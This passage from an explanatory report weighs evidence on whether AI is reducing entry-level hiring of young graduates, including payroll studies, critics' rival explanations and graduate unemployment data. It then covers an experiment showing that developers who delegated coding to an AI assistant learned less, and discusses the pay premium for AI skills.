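The study's main finding is a 19% shortfall among the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI. If their numbers had grown by 10%, like those of other workers their age, there would be 110 of them for every 100 in November 2022. Instead, there are 89, which is 19% fewer. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing.

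Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 hardly changed between November 2022 and June 2026, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. For every 100 workers of that age in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. Employment had shifted towards the less exposed occupations, which does little to help someone who has just spent four years training for one of the shrinking ones.

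Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. Base pay hardly changed either, although the records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. The people affected were therefore those trying to enter the exposed occupations, including new graduates.

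Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use the chatbot Claude, which Anthropic sorts into automation and augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of extra automation in an occupation. Augmentation made no clear difference at that age and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Studies of learning found a similar pattern, in that students who had AI do the work tended to learn less than students who used it for explanations.

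The researchers suggest that AI is a better substitute for codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, than for tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. Graduates start work with plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and the pattern disappears once they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

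### Allowing for trouble at particular firms

A firm can cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as losing a big customer. If firms in trouble happened to employ many young people in exposed jobs, their cuts would be wrongly attributed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a struggling firm cuts both its young customer service agents and its young warehouse workers by 10%, the comparison shows no effect. If it cuts the agents by 15% and the warehouse workers by 8%, only the difference of about 7 percentage points counts as an effect.

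This method produced the 16% relative decline that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported as their headline result in the November 2025 version of the paper. That estimate is now much less certain. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and filled in missing job titles from workers' own records. With the new data and the sample rules of August 2025, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations is about 5%, down from 11%, and could be due to chance. The decline in the second most exposed fifth is about 12%, similar to before and statistically significant.

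Looser rules, which admit more small firms, give declines of about 7% and 11%, both significant. If AI is the cause, it is odd that the second most exposed group loses more than the most exposed one, though the exposure ratings are rough enough that the order of the two groups is uncertain.

The paper now leads with the 19% instead, because that figure needs no modelling. But it also doesn't adjust for problems at particular firms, so it may overstate AI's effect. The within-firm figures may understate that effect, because if AI lets a company hire fewer people of every kind, the method attributes the overall cut to the company's own problems and excludes it. A student can reasonably take the 19% as a measure of how much harder these jobs have become to get, but not of how much AI is responsible.

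### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the slump began too early for AI to have caused it. They are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their evidence on timing is strong. In their sample of more than 238 million American job advertisements, those for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT appeared, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The US central bank began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years in March 2022.

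They also doubt that companies could have reacted so fast. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Late that year, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

Their third point is that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. In line with this explanation, advertisements for junior posts in exposed occupations fell no faster than those for senior posts.

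Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer all three points, some more convincingly than others. They used estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to a rise in interest rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive, because rate rises hit occupations such as construction hardest. The estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

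*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) concedes that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once firm-level shocks are accounted for, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This makes the study's case more believable, since companies had had time to adopt the tools by 2024.

Their reply to the ageing argument is that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the level needed to maintain their numbers, but did not do so for other workers. They also find a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees and new recruits arrive at all ages. The ageing argument matters less to students than to economists. Someone who cannot get a first job is no better off if the cause is a general hiring freeze rather than AI, although freezes usually end.

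Critics also attribute the decline in young people's employment to technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. But the pandemic did distort hiring more widely. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and over-hiring cannot easily explain them.

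Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. New recruits are harder to train remotely, so companies may prefer people who already know the job. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside.

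The payroll study's estimate for AI exposure falls only slightly after allowing for remote work, and exposed jobs also lost ground in occupations that people cannot do from home. Lambert and Schindler applied a similar test to online professional profiles and found that remote work accounted for most of the pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on ADP's records, AI exposure again explained more than remote work did. The result therefore depends on the data used, and it isn't yet clear which data are better.

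The table shows the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 after the researchers allow for each rival explanation. It uses a longer-running set of firms, followed since 2018, and compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 8 |
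| Remote work | −15 | 9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | 10 |
| All three | −8 | 11 |

Allowing for education reduces the estimated effect of AI the most, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so exposure to AI and graduate work largely overlap. If something else hurt graduates in particular, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is nearer the truth. But if AI is good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes some of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs since 2024, but the effect could well be half the headline figure or less.

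### Other data, smaller effects

ADP's customers include too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent the whole economy, and young people may have found work at small companies outside the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records, but only about 2 points, and not statistically significant, in a large government household survey.

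The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. The results differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs fell slightly behind their peers in ADP's records but did much better than them in the government survey, although revised population estimates may explain part of this. A graduate hoping to join a bank or a consultancy therefore has firmer grounds for worry than one hoping to work for a hospital.

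Several studies find little or no effect of AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite two from 2025, one using detailed Danish records in which AI made no difference to earnings or hours, and an American analysis that found no break in employment trends after ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson works, reviews two more. One linked exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors up to 2024, while the other, based on US Census data, found that companies in exposed industries hired fewer young people soon after ChatGPT's release, although some of that trend may have started earlier.

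*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent study and covers the summer of 2026. It focuses on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Using a monthly government survey, Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

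This finding is reassuring about a sudden collapse, but the comparison could miss a slow decline. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so any damage AI did between 2023 and 2025 is already part of the baseline. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop also counts as employed.

*Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, attributes rising unemployment among young graduates to low hiring in every industry, not just those that employ many graduates. Employers are recruiting less and workers are staying in their jobs. EPI adds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, and that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees.

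The first point is strong because there is certainly a general slowdown. The others are weaker. An occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners, which is what the payroll records show for exposed jobs. And customer service, one of the most exposed kinds of work, often requires no degree, so AI could harm workers with and without degrees at once.

### Graduate unemployment in 2026

The New York Fed publishes the standard American figures on people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026, and fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest level for more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). That is still 1.6 percentage points higher than in March 2019.

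The comparison with other workers is more troubling. Graduates usually have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but in early 2026 the rate was 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% overall, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. This reversal began before ChatGPT. Employ America, a research group, notes that recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers just before the pandemic, and again from early 2021.

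Another 42.5% of recent graduates with jobs are underemployed, which means that their work does not usually require a degree. The rate reached this level at the end of 2025, its highest since 2020, according to the New York Fed. The figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes people in well-paid jobs, people in jobs that lead to better ones, and people who would have been underemployed in any year.

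So a student at a typical American university is still very likely to find work, but less likely than a few years ago to quickly find an office job that AI can partly do. All these figures are American, and the British students who spoke to Jisc will enter a different labour market.

### Learning on the job with AI

Students' second fear is that they will leave university without the skills they need. Most of the evidence on this concerns schools and universities, but one experiment tested software developers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, an add-on to the programming language Python that lets a program do several things at once. All used Python regularly, and more than half had coded for at least seven years, but none knew Trio.

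Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without help. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio, but did not involve writing code.

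The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was 17 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations, and was largest on finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The group without AI also started slightly ahead, as six of its members had full marks on an earlier quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group. The experiment is still good evidence that AI reduced learning here, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result.

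The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began alone, then left more and more to it | 22 min | 35% |
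| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

People who stayed curious about the code did about as well as those without AI, or better. The top row is the most useful for a student, since these people let the AI write the program and still learned how it worked, taking about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the 26 people were split across six patterns, with about four in each, and, as at Middlebury, they chose their own approach. Those who worked without AI had to deal with their own errors, and Shen and Tamkin believe this is how they learned.

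Middlebury students who used AI learned slightly more, but the developers' task was closer to the Esperanto practice, because the assistant could do the work that would have taught the developers. Their weakness at finding errors could matter in any test an employer sets without AI, and later on the job, where somebody has to notice when the AI's code is wrong.

Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI is faster but shallower, and one said that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, and asked only about the project's conventions, business rules and design. This may save everyone time, but it may also give beginners fewer chances to pick up the tacit knowledge that seems to have protected older workers.

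Nobody has yet measured whether graduates as a whole are less able when they start work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper, explains why this is difficult. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while records of how millions of people use AI do not show what they learned.

### Do employers pay for AI skills?

The third fear, of lacking AI skills, pushes students to use AI more. Employers do seem to value these skills. In June 2026 the consulting firm PwC reported that workers with AI skills earn 62% more on average, according to the Fortune article *AI is remaking the workforce faster than universities can decide how* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

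Students should not expect a 62% pay rise for learning to write prompts. This average compares different people, and those with AI skills may also have more experience or work in better-paid fields. The skills range from building AI systems, which takes years of training, to using a chatbot well, which nearly every student now claims to do. A skill that everyone has earns no premium, although someone can still lose a job for lacking it. The payroll study offers a little evidence against a general bonus for beginners, since starting pay for young recruits has not risen noticeably faster in the most exposed occupations than in others. But the study records who works in exposed jobs and doesn't measure their AI skills.

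Students also complain that universities do not prepare them. Amanda Cullen, a first-year student at North Carolina State University, told Fortune that most of her classes do not allow AI. Speaking about its use in careers, she said, "we should know how to do it in school". Another student at the university took an introductory Python course that allowed AI for assignments but required students to upload their prompts and the AI's replies.

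Courses like that may ease the conflict between the second fear and the third. A student who avoids AI keeps practising but doesn't learn to use a tool she will probably need, while one who leaves the work to AI learns little beyond how to use it. The top scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment avoided both problems by asking the AI about the code they had been given. A lecturer can see from an uploaded transcript whether a student did the same, and an unaided test at the end of the course would show whether this approach worked.
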